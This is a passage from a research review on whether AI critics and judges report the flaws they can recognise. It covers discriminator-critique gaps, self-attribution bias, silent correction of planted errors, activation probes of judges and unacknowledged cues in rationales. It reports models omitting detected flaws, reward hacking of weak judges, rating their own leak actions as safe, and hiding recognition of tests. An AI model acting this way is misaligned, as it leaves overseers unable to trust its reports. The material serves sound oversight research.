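The boilerplate reassurances of Bai and colleagues' overtrained models are an early example from constitutional training itself. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea but then added a kind reassurance that didn't suit the question, telling the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offering to listen.

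It isn't clear why training didn't discourage the boilerplate. The feedback model may have recognised it but been asked only about harm, or the comparisons it labelled may have contained too little boilerplate for the preference model to learn to penalise it. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and this seemed to help. That suggests the critic could recognise at least some of the problem when a principle covered it. The researchers could make this change because the boilerplate was obvious to anyone who read the answers. A flaw that readers don't notice could spread in the same way without prompting anyone to rewrite the principles.

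In 2023 some commentators worried more broadly that feedback from a model would amplify that model's own failures. If the critic is a copy of the policy, the mistakes that the policy makes most often may also be the ones that the critic is worst at reporting. Experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm, and later results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe studies where a model answers a question many times and treats its own most common answer as correct. In one, this raised a model's score on competition mathematics from 12.9 to 40.2. In another, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising. (A separate critic helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.)

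### Whether human audits would catch the problem

Developers still read samples of what their models write, and Bai and colleagues say they want to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. A person who notices a pattern during an audit can change the constitution and train again, which does more than correct one reward. This may well be enough for flaws that a careful reader would notice.

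Audits help less with flaws that take an expert hours to find. If the critic never reports such a flaw, and auditors only correct individual rewards, they would have to catch it in more than a sixth of the answers that contain it before the flaw stopped increasing the model's average reward. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by using a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it in one step in ten was enough for most stalled runs to recover, but not collapsed runs. Those needed it every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

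The choice of which problems to audit also matters. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, outside labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random. A critic that reports its suspicions would help people choose what to audit, so audits can't fully replace honest reports. Bai and colleagues also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people have not observed closely.

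An easier check is to add a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of rubric criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. A constant gap may mean only that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is adapting to the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found such a trend with a weak medical judge, according to Gupta and Joshi. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent. A strong judge showed no such trend. This is encouraging, but the comparison would miss a flaw that neither judge reports.

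### Debate and amplification

Two well-known proposals for supervising advanced AI also depend on honest reports. In *debate*, models argue against each other in front of a human judge. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Saunders and colleagues describe a minimal debate in which one model answers a question, a model critiques the answer, and the judge accepts the answer unless the critique is helpful. Under this rule, the judge accepts a flawed answer if the critic doesn't report its flaws.

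A full debate gives models a better incentive, since an opponent who detects a flaw can win by naming it. But the opponent must be able to explain the flaw, and the judge must be able to follow the explanation. Amplification likewise needs assistants that honestly report what they find. Christiano and colleagues think ELK would remain unsolved even if all of this worked, because a model may need far less training to gain knowledge than an assistant would need to learn to explain it. For example, a network that can explain why a protein folds as it does might need much more training than one that only predicts how it folds. A debater with only the predictive kind of knowledge could detect that an answer was wrong but have no argument to offer the judge.

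## Whether critics write down the flaws they can recognise

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how fully a model's critiques report the flaws it can recognise in an answer. They fine-tuned each OpenAI model jointly on human demonstrations of answering, flagging flawed answers and writing critiques, so they expected a mistake the model "knew about" in one task to be available to it in the others.

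The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The answer to a question about the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it should mention the video game.

### Three ways to choose between two answers

It is hard to compare a yes-or-no judgement with a paragraph of criticism directly. Saunders and colleagues therefore turned each ability into a way of choosing between two answers that the model had written to the same question:

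- *Generation*: take either answer at random. This gives the model's average quality.
- *Discrimination*: have the model score how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and keep the one with the lower score.
- *Critique*: have the model write a critique of each answer, let people judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and keep the answer with the less serious one.

The model has to write a critique even if the answer is perfect, and an invalid critique counts as the least serious kind. People then rate the chosen answers. The *discriminator-critique gap* is the quality of the answers chosen by discrimination minus the quality of those chosen by critique. If the gap is positive, the model is better at telling the two answers apart than a person relying on its critiques.

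One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a random one of the two, with ties counting as half a win. Half the time the two are the same answer, which is a tie. So if a method picks the better answer with probability *p*, then

win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × p = 0.25 + p/2

Random choice scores 0.50 and perfect choice 0.75. If choosing by discrimination gives the better summary 70 percent of the time and choosing by critique does so 60 percent of the time, the win rates are 0.60 and 0.55, a gap of 5 percentage points out of a possible 25.

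### The gaps found in 2022

On summaries, the models were better at telling good from bad than their critiques showed, and this gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

On artificial tasks, where a program could check everything, the results varied. The gap was positive on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the answer must satisfy a list of clauses and a valid critique names a clause that it fails. It was negative on six-digit addition, where the critique must correct a wrong digit, and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage. (An appendix adds alphabetising words to the negative results.)

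For summaries, Saunders and colleagues also sampled eight critiques of each answer. People chose better when they saw all eight, and also when they saw only the one the model rated most helpful. Neither method seemed to match discrimination, so sampling a single weak critique by chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The quality ratings are shaky because they came from labellers, who often missed flaws when they worked without a model's critiques. The models are also old and were trained only by imitation, so they were unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. The method is more relevant to today's critics than the size of the gap.

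### Why the gap can be negative

A negative gap is more likely to come from outside checks on the critiques than from a model explaining flaws it cannot recognise. A person or program checks each critique but not the discriminator's scores, so the critic can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in and let the checker reject it if it is wrong.

RACE shows how much this can help. Take a passage with two questions and four options each, and suppose that one of the two answer sheets is fully correct and the other has one mistake. A critique has to say which question is wrong and give the right option, so there are six possible critiques of each sheet. Only one of the six is valid for the flawed sheet, and none is valid for the correct one. A critic that guesses blindly finds the mistake one time in six, and otherwise the choice is a coin toss:

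p = 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 ≈ 0.58

A discriminator that guesses blindly picks the better sheet half the time. The gap is then about −4 points, although neither the discriminator nor the critic has detected anything. A negative or zero gap therefore doesn't show that a critic reports everything it detects, since lucky guesses can hide omissions. This luck favours the critic, which makes the positive gap on summaries more convincing.

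Writing a critique may also help a model think, as working through a sum on paper helps a person. If so, the critique would reflect information the model did not have when it gave its flaw score.

A positive gap is also ambiguous, because a discriminator can use cues such as an author's writing style. Style can't explain the result on 3-SAT, where the answer is a list of true and false values, but a model might still detect signs that a list is probably wrong without finding the clause that fails. The gap therefore combines flaws that the critic could have named with suspicions that it could have reported but not tied to a specific flaw.

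### Bugs that the critic caught and the discriminator missed

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, returned to the question at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to detect, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did.

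They also trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with the code, adding extra data for as long as it helped. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. This suggests that a discriminator doesn't capture every bug a model can detect.

McAleese and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that a discriminator is not an upper limit on what a model knows, and they left the gap to future work. Their critic and discriminator were trained separately, unlike the single model of 2022, so the two may have learned different things. Some catches may also be luck, because critiques that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more. More importantly, the 54 percent covers only bugs that the discriminator missed. An estimate of omissions would need the share of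 bugs that the discriminator spotted and the critic left out.

The study does show how much a critic's report depends on settings that have little to do with detection. The researchers sampled 28 partial and complete critiques for each piece of code and chose one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. Without any retraining, raising the bonus produced critiques that were more complete but contained more false complaints. Reinforcement learning alone had the opposite effect, making the critic more cautious and teaching it to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The researchers didn't test whether the critic could still recognise those errors.

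### The same error as one's own and as someone else's

In the supervised stage of the 2022 constitutional pipeline, the model criticised an answer it had just written. Several recent experiments test whether having just written an answer affects how a model criticises it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one, the user's message contains the error and the model replies. In the other, the error is in the model's own unfinished reply and the model continues from there. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model explained that the answer is 2. When "The answer is 3" was in its own reply, it simply stopped. Tsui scored whether the model reached the right answer, and defined the shortfall as

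1 − (accuracy when the error is its own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4 percent of errors in school mathematics problems when they came from the user and 65.5 percent when they were in its own reply, a relative drop of 33 percent. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average drop was 64.5 percent. Tsui calls this a "self-correction blind spot", although the models can correct many of these errors when a user presents them.

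Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89.3 percent on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models on Tsui's three sets of problems.

| Problems | Error in own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

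"But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in the usual fine-tuning datasets contains no such words, because people write and prefer polished answers. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its shortfall by 76 percent. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no shortfall.

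The models in these results were continuing an answer, whereas a critic is asked to evaluate one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate actions and code, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to their own earlier output. In a fresh conversation, a working code patch would get a higher correctness rating than a failing one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings rose most for patches that didn't work.

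Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered, while telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

Khullar and colleagues also argue that the effect is strongest when the model really did produce the work, and weak or absent when someone else's work is placed in its turn. Their plotted comparison for code is poor evidence of this, because it changes the rater too. GPT-5 rates its own code in one condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code in the other. The comparison between a fresh conversation and the model's own turn doesn't have this problem. (Whether a model prefers its own answers to other models' answers is a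 separate question.)

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found almost no difference between written reviews in the original session and reviews by the same model in a new session. The study used 30 pieces of code and documentation, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. On a measure that combines finding the planted errors with avoiding other complaints, reviews scored 27.1 percent in the original session and 28.6 percent in the new one, a difference that was not significant. Writing a review is closer to a critic's real job than giving a rating, but the evidence is weak. Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one run because most of its findings also appeared in the script that had created the files. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, so the session was not the only difference between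 the two conditions.

Large differences can be misleading too. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents in a chain of companies had to work out where a defect had entered. With three companies, GPT agents were right 13.4 percent of the time when the defect began in their own company and 44.3 percent when it began in another. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared agents at equal distances from the source, so it was not evidence that agents were protecting their own company. Agents near the source saw the defect arrive in the material they received and naturally blamed someone earlier in the chain. Tsui's and Khullar's designs have the large advantage of holding the error fixed, though neither can fully separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation.

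### Whether "Wait" reveals an omission

When a model corrects itself after "Wait", it may have detected the error earlier and left it out, or it may not have checked until the extra word led it to write more working and find the error. Tsui's scores are consistent with both explanations because they record only the final answer.

Two features of the test make the recovery hard to interpret. First, every item contained an error, so "Wait" was always a correct hint that something was wrong. Adding it to correct answers too would show how often models abandon them. Second, about half of the trivial questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, so a model that switches whenever it reads "Wait" gets them right without detecting anything. Switching answers can't explain the gains in school mathematics, where the model has to work out a new answer.

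Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, provide better evidence that a model can respond to an error without mentioning it. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of models that reason before answering. In 55 to 78 percent of school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their working and then gave the correct final answer. The models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent of problems. In one case the working ended with an answer of $20, but the reply gave the correct answer of $18.

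To test whether the models were ignoring the faulty working and solving the problem again, Phan and colleagues hid the original question in one experiment and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Silent recovery continued in both. This suggests that the models responded to the error in some way rather than starting completely afresh, though a model could still redo part of the calculation as it writes the answer. Models also correct errors silently when they use software tools. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), which planted errors in models' earlier tool calls, lists "correction without reflection" among the common failures. In either case, an overseer who reads only the explanation would not learn about the error.

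Both kinds of result are smaller when the errors are natural rather than planted. When Tsui took mistakes that three small models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, depending on the model and the type of problem. Phan and colleagues found silent recovery in at most 1.9 percent of ordinary school problems, but the models reasoned through most of those problems correctly. The model with the 1.9 percent rate made errors in its working on 17.5 percent of the problems, and it recovered silently in about 11 percent of those cases. Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so we would expect it to be able to correct them. Its natural errors are more likely to reflect something it doesn't know.

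The evidence so far shows that a short prompt can make detection much more likely. To show that a critic had already detected a flaw and left it out before "Wait" appeared, researchers would need to measure detection just before that word, for example with a probe or by asking a copy of the model at that point how likely the answer is to be right. Whether the critic detected the flaw before or after the prompt may matter less for designing a critic, since a prompt to reconsider helps in both cases, than for judging whether its first report was complete.

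### Reasoning models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 comparison on reasoning models. A repeat would need a new design, because these models usually write out their working before they give a verdict, so discrimination already includes something like a critique. It may be more useful to compare the working with the final report.

In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 3,146 flawed questions, such as one about the anatomy of the skull with a geometric diagram attached, without warning them to look for flaws. On average, five reasoning models pointed out the flaw in their working in 47 percent of cases, but in their reply in only 28 percent. An average of 46 percent of the flaws noted in the working were missing from the reply. The share missing was 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 68 percent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision.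 The models differed far more in what they told the user than in what they noted in their working.

This is the closest recent measurement of omission, but it concerns flaws in users' questions rather than in the answers a critic evaluates. It also counts a reply that fixes the flaw without mentioning it as a failure to report it. Some of the unreported flaws may be doubts that the model raised and then dismissed, perhaps wrongly. Detection is measured only from the model's written working, so flaws that a model detected but didn't write down there aren't counted.

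Instructions make a large difference to whether a model points out flaws. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) found that models recognised faulty science questions much more often when asked to check them than when asked to answer them. Inviting the model to explain anything that prevented a valid answer didn't close the gap. In 646 cases the researchers examined, GPT-4 called a question faulty when checking it but didn't mention the fault when answering. In many of these, GPT-4 may not have checked the question when answering, since the two responses came from separate prompts.

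In other cases, critics seem to leave out a flaw because they didn't detect it. According to *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), reasoning models tend to accept flawed reasoning when it ends in a valid answer, while people reliably object to it. The models were especially likely to overlook missing or out-of-order steps. The bias also appeared in their internal activity, which suggests that they often failed to detect the flaw.

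## What a judge's internal activity holds that its verdict omits

A critic may detect a flaw and write nothing about it, even in its written reasoning, which leaves its activations as the remaining place to look. Mukherjee and Sitaram examined the activations of 64 open-weight models, including 50 judges that compare two answers and name the better one. They asked whether a judge that picks the wrong answer still holds the information needed to pick the right one, where "right" means the answer people had preferred.

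### How a probe reads a frozen judge

The judge is "frozen", meaning that its weights don't change during the experiment. It reads a question and two answers, and Mukherjee and Sitaram record its activations just before it names a winner. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which modifies the activations it receives from the one before. Mukherjee and Sitaram apply the model's final output step to the activations at every layer, as if the computation had stopped there. This gives one number per layer for how far the model leans towards answer A. They repeat the run with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results, which cancels out any fixed preference for the first position.

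The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. For a judge with 40 layers,

P(A is better) = σ(b + w₁v₁ + … + w₄₀v₄₀)

where v is the lean at each layer and σ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers fit the 40 weights and the constant b to human labels on part of the data, then test the probe on the rest. One judge in the study has 23.6 billion parameters, and its probe has 41. A second, fuller probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers, so it can find information that the judge's own output step would not pick up.

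If a probe can predict human preferences on pairs it wasn't trained on, the judge's activations contain information that correlates with those preferences. This doesn't show that the judge detected any particular flaw, because the labels record only which answer people preferred overall.

### The gap on adversarial pairs

LLMBar is a benchmark for judges. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better on the surface, for instance because it is longer or more polished. The verdicts of the 50 judges, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The simple probe reached 75.8 percent and the fuller one 84.6 percent. On the easy part, the same judges' verdicts had a median agreement of 89 percent.

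These figures need care because a rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent on the same pairs. The benchmark is designed to make the bad answers tempting, and one of the main ways it does this is by making them longer. A probe could therefore detect length in the activations and learn from the labels that the shorter answer is usually better.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and subtracted the part of the probe's input that these features could predict. The fuller probe's accuracy fell to 68.6 percent. With shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn, the same procedure scored 50.7 percent, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the remaining accuracy. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4 percent. The verdicts scored 48.2 percent, about what we would expect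 from judges that always picked the longer answer.

Subtracting the surface features removed nearly half of the fuller probe's lead over chance. The remaining signal is substantial and appeared in all 50 judges. But the researchers subtracted only features they had measured, so the probe may still have relied on an unmeasured one, such as a confident tone.

### A test for when a probe will help

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the same comparison on seven other benchmarks. For each one, they also trained a classifier on answer length alone and called its accuracy the *surface-confound score*. The table gives this score and the average agreement with human labels as percentages.

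| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Simple probe | Fuller probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
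| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The simple probe tends to gain more over a verdict from a single order on benchmarks where length alone predicts the label better. The rank correlation is 0.90, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 whichever benchmark the researchers drop. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the activations when the length-only score is above about 75 percent.

Part of this correlation would arise even if the judges held no hidden judgement of quality. A probe can decode length from the activations, which helps it most where length predicts the label. The score is still an easy way to check whether verdicts on a set of comparisons are likely to be wrong, although it requires a small sample of human labels.

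### What happens when harm is the question

The two benchmarks closest to constitutional training, PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) and HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons), are at the bottom of the table. The probes beat the averaged verdict by 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF but did worse than it by 1.9 and 2.7 points on HH-RLHF. Showing each pair in both orders, which requires no labels, had already raised agreement by 4.4 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.1 on HH-RLHF.

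A smaller experiment used four judges and 256 human labels per benchmark. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the simple probe scored 59.2 percent, the judges' ordinary verdicts scored 66.7 percent, and light fine-tuning with the same labels reached 75.3 percent. So the labels contained a pattern that a model could learn, but the probe didn't detect it in the frozen activations.

The large gap on LLMBar is therefore a poor guide to what critics leave out when they judge harm. When answers differ more in harm than in polish, the verdict seems to reflect most of what a simple probe can recover. This is mildly reassuring about omissions, but a probe that is right only 62 percent of the time could easily miss information that is there. A rare, subtle harm that the judge detected but failed to report would also barely change these averages. In addition, the labels are broad preferences, while the 2022 critic applied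 one principle at a time.

Training a probe for harm also requires human labels, which constitutional training was meant to reduce. Developers might be willing to collect a few hundred, but on this evidence they should start by averaging over both orders of the responses.

If a critic favours long answers, the policy will learn during training to write them, including long answers that are worse. Comparisons that were initially neutral about length could then start to resemble the adversarial pairs. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could check by recalculating the surface-confound score on fresh answers from the policy.

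### Rubric scoring

Many current critics score one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected probes to have no advantage here, because there is no second answer of a different length to sway the verdict. They tested this on two benchmarks in Indian languages, with 50 judges on one and 44 on the other, and 80 human scores for each. The judges' scores had correlations of −0.006 and 0.013 with the human scores, and the probes' scores had correlations of 0.017 and −0.053.

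The prediction held, but the test is weak. The judges' scores had essentially no relation to the human scores, so these models may have been unable to evaluate the answers, which would leave a probe no information to recover. We can't learn much from this result about a competent critic that scores English answers and leaves something out of its verdict.

*Beyond the Surface* (Lai et al., 2025) found an advantage in this kind of scoring by combining the probabilities that a frozen judge gives to each possible score at different layers, instead of using the last layer alone. This improved on the best alternative method by up to 7.5 percent. Lai and colleagues tried it because their preliminary tests had shown that the middle and upper layers often agree with people better than the final layer does. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the two results by proposing that internal readings help whenever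 the error enters at the output stage, whether through surface cues or badly calibrated scores. That is plausible, but we can't predict much from it unless we can tell beforehand where the error enters, and the surface-confound score covers only surface cues.

### Whether the probe supplies the judgement

A more basic worry about all these results is that the probe is trained on people's labels of which answer is right, so the judgment may come from the probe rather than the judge. A judge's activations encode many features of the text, such as its topic, its tone and whether it mentions what the user asked for. With enough labels, a probe could learn which combination of these features predicts people's choices, even if the judge never combined them.

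Some of Mukherjee and Sitaram's own findings support this. On the adversarial pairs, reading the judge's lean without training a probe gave the wrong answer at every layer, and averaging the lean across all layers scored 46.1 percent. So no layer leaned toward the right answer, measured in terms of the judge's own output, before a later layer reversed it. The probes also generalized poorly. When tested on benchmarks left out of their training, they beat the verdict on only one of eight. A probe fitted to several datasets together did transfer, but gained only about 3 points. If the probes had found a general sense of which answer is better, they should have done well on almost any benchmark.

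The best evidence on the other side comes from probes that use no human labels. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave a model two texts followed by a verdict, such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", and then the same prompt ending in "Choice 2". They recorded the activations on each version's final word and subtracted one from the other to remove what the two versions share. After correcting for the average effect of the words "1" and "2", they took the direction along which the differences varied most. They hypothesized that this direction would separate verdicts the model agrees with from those it doesn't.

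Across six datasets and four model families, the label-free probes matched human judgments better than prompting did, except in one model with half a billion parameters. (The method finds a direction but not which end of it means "agree", so it still needs a little outside information.) Maiya and colleagues also fitted probes on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts. All the methods did worse there, but for Llama 3.1 70B, performance fell less with probes than with prompting on all but one part. Because those probes were not fitted on adversarial examples, they could not have learned from them that short answers win.

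Maiya and colleagues' results may also help explain why Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transferred poorly. Label-free probes from different datasets mostly pointed in similar directions, while probes fitted to labels pointed in almost unrelated ones. Fitting a probe to labels seems to make it track whatever predicts people's choices on that particular dataset.

So the labels explain part of the gap, but the label-free results make it unlikely that they explain all of it. The probe's 84.6 percent on LLMBar reflects both what the judge's activations hold and what the labels taught the probe, and we can't say how much comes from each. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models, whose activations hold rich information about quality even when the models are weak at writing.

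Maiya and colleagues read the activations after the verdict was already in the text, so their probes may measure a model's response to a stated verdict rather than what it had computed before choosing one. A critic could detect that its verdict is wrong only after stating it.

### Whether the judge uses what the probe finds

Probing can't settle this, so researchers edit the activations while the judge is running. Mukherjee and Sitaram did so in 41 judges. In one test they copied in activations from a run with the two answers swapped, and looked for the earliest layer at which this changed the verdict. The median was 58 percent of the way through the network, whereas reading the verdict directly from the activations only worked at about 91 percent. The verdict thus depends on the middle layers well before a simple reading can recover it. (The depths are approximate, as the researchers tried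 ten layers per judge on 8 to 12 pairs.)

Switching off a few components that carried position bias reduced that bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random components. Removing the direction that represents length turned the preference for longer answers into a slight preference for shorter ones. But agreement with human labels stayed the same. If the length bias had been masking correct judgements, removing it should have raised agreement at least slightly.

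*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that pushing a judge's activations along the direction of a bias produced biased scores for clean answers, and pushing them the other way restored normal scores for biased ones. Pushes of the same size in random directions had roughly a tenth of the effect.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used interventions to find out why a judge's verdict changes with the format of the question. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the internal connections that carried the evaluation in five models. They found a shared set that served both formats, followed by separate components that turned the result into a number or a word. Switching off the shared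 set destroyed the model's ability to judge. In four of the models, doing so damaged factual knowledge no more than switching off the same number of random components, and often much less. A developer who changes a rubric from a five-point scale to yes or no may therefore change the reward without changing what the critic detects.

These experiments show that particular internal components influence verdicts. The probes show that the judge's activations contain information about human preferences, at least in comparisons where surface features mislead the judge. Neither result shows that the judge used that information to reach its verdict, and one experiment suggests it did not. When Maiya and colleagues blocked every layer of their models from writing along the probe's direction, verdict accuracy changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models may hold the same information in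 several directions, so blocking one makes no difference. They may also use different activations to form a judgement than to react to one.

### Recovered signals as labels and warnings

A probe can be useful whether or not the judge uses the information the probe detects. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled a set of answer pairs using the judge's verdicts, a probe and people, and trained small policies directly on each set of labels. They tested how often each policy favoured the answer that people preferred. With pairs from LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so 46.3 percent of the time when trained on the verdicts, 78.7 percent when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5 percent when trained on the human labels.

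The probe labels closed about 90 percent of the gap, but always preferring the shorter answer would score about 80 percent on such pairs. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the policy learned to value good answers or short ones. The gains on RewardBench 2 were between 1 and 3 points, and the researchers didn't test on a benchmark about harm. They also fixed the labels before training began, so the policy couldn't adapt to the probe's mistakes, as it could if the probe supplied the reward during reinforcement learning.

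*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) similarly uses probes to extend existing preference labels to more data for fine-tuning. It finds that even pretrained models encode information about preferences, which is relevant to the 2022 pipeline because the critic there was typically a plain pretrained model.

Developers can also use probes to decide when not to trust a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the probe's confidence with the judge's own for choosing which cases to pass to a person. On LLMBar the probe scored 0.82 and the judge 0.43, which is worse than chance, so the judge tended to be more confident when it was wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF the scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, and on HH-RLHF the judge did slightly better. The probe's confidence therefore adds little to the judge's own on these two harm-related sets, and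 it doesn't indicate what the person should look for.

### Translating activations into text

A tool that put activations into words could identify the flaw itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original, on the principle that the description must contain what is in the activation for this to work.

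This avoids the problem with human labels, since nobody tells the tool the right answer. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description could help reconstruct the activation and still include plausible details that weren't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative over training, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

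They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and did not mention that the situation might be a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that the description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test in more than 5 percent of cases. In most of those evaluations, the model hardly ever said so. This is a kind of omission, but it concerns the model's own situation rather than a flaw in an answer it was judging.

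A similar experiment on a critic would be easy to design. Researchers could translate the critic's activations on the invented Brown and Wilson citation into text, and check whether that text expresses doubt more often than it does for a genuine source. If doubt did appear more often, and the critique praised the sourcing, that would be much more specific evidence of an omission than a probe result favoring one answer.

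Anthropic expects tools that read activations to matter more as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations.

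## Whether a critic's stated reasons explain its verdict

A critic's written reasons are easier to inspect than its activations, which take special tools to read. But those reasons can sound sensible, and even be right about the answer, without naming what led to the verdict. To check, researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes and whether the reasons mention what they changed.

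### Exchanging the labels on two answers

In a cue-swap experiment, a judge compares two fixed answers, each with a label that should not matter. For example, the labels might date the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950. The judge picks the better answer and gives a reason. The researchers then swap the labels and ask again. If the judge now picks the other answer, the labels changed the verdict, and a faithful rationale would mention them.

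Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this experiment on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit dataset, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels gave a date, a source (such as a human or a language model), or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. For each kind of label, the researchers report a *verdict shift rate* and an *acknowledgement rate*, the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label.

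The verdict shift rate is a net figure. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study with two judges, gives the raw counts. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 factual pairs when the label dated it to 2025, and in 42 when the label dated it to 1950. The shift is 30, so at least 30 verdicts changed, but as many as 86 could have changed if changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

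The table gives some of the 2026 results.

| Judge | Material | Label | Verdict shift | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
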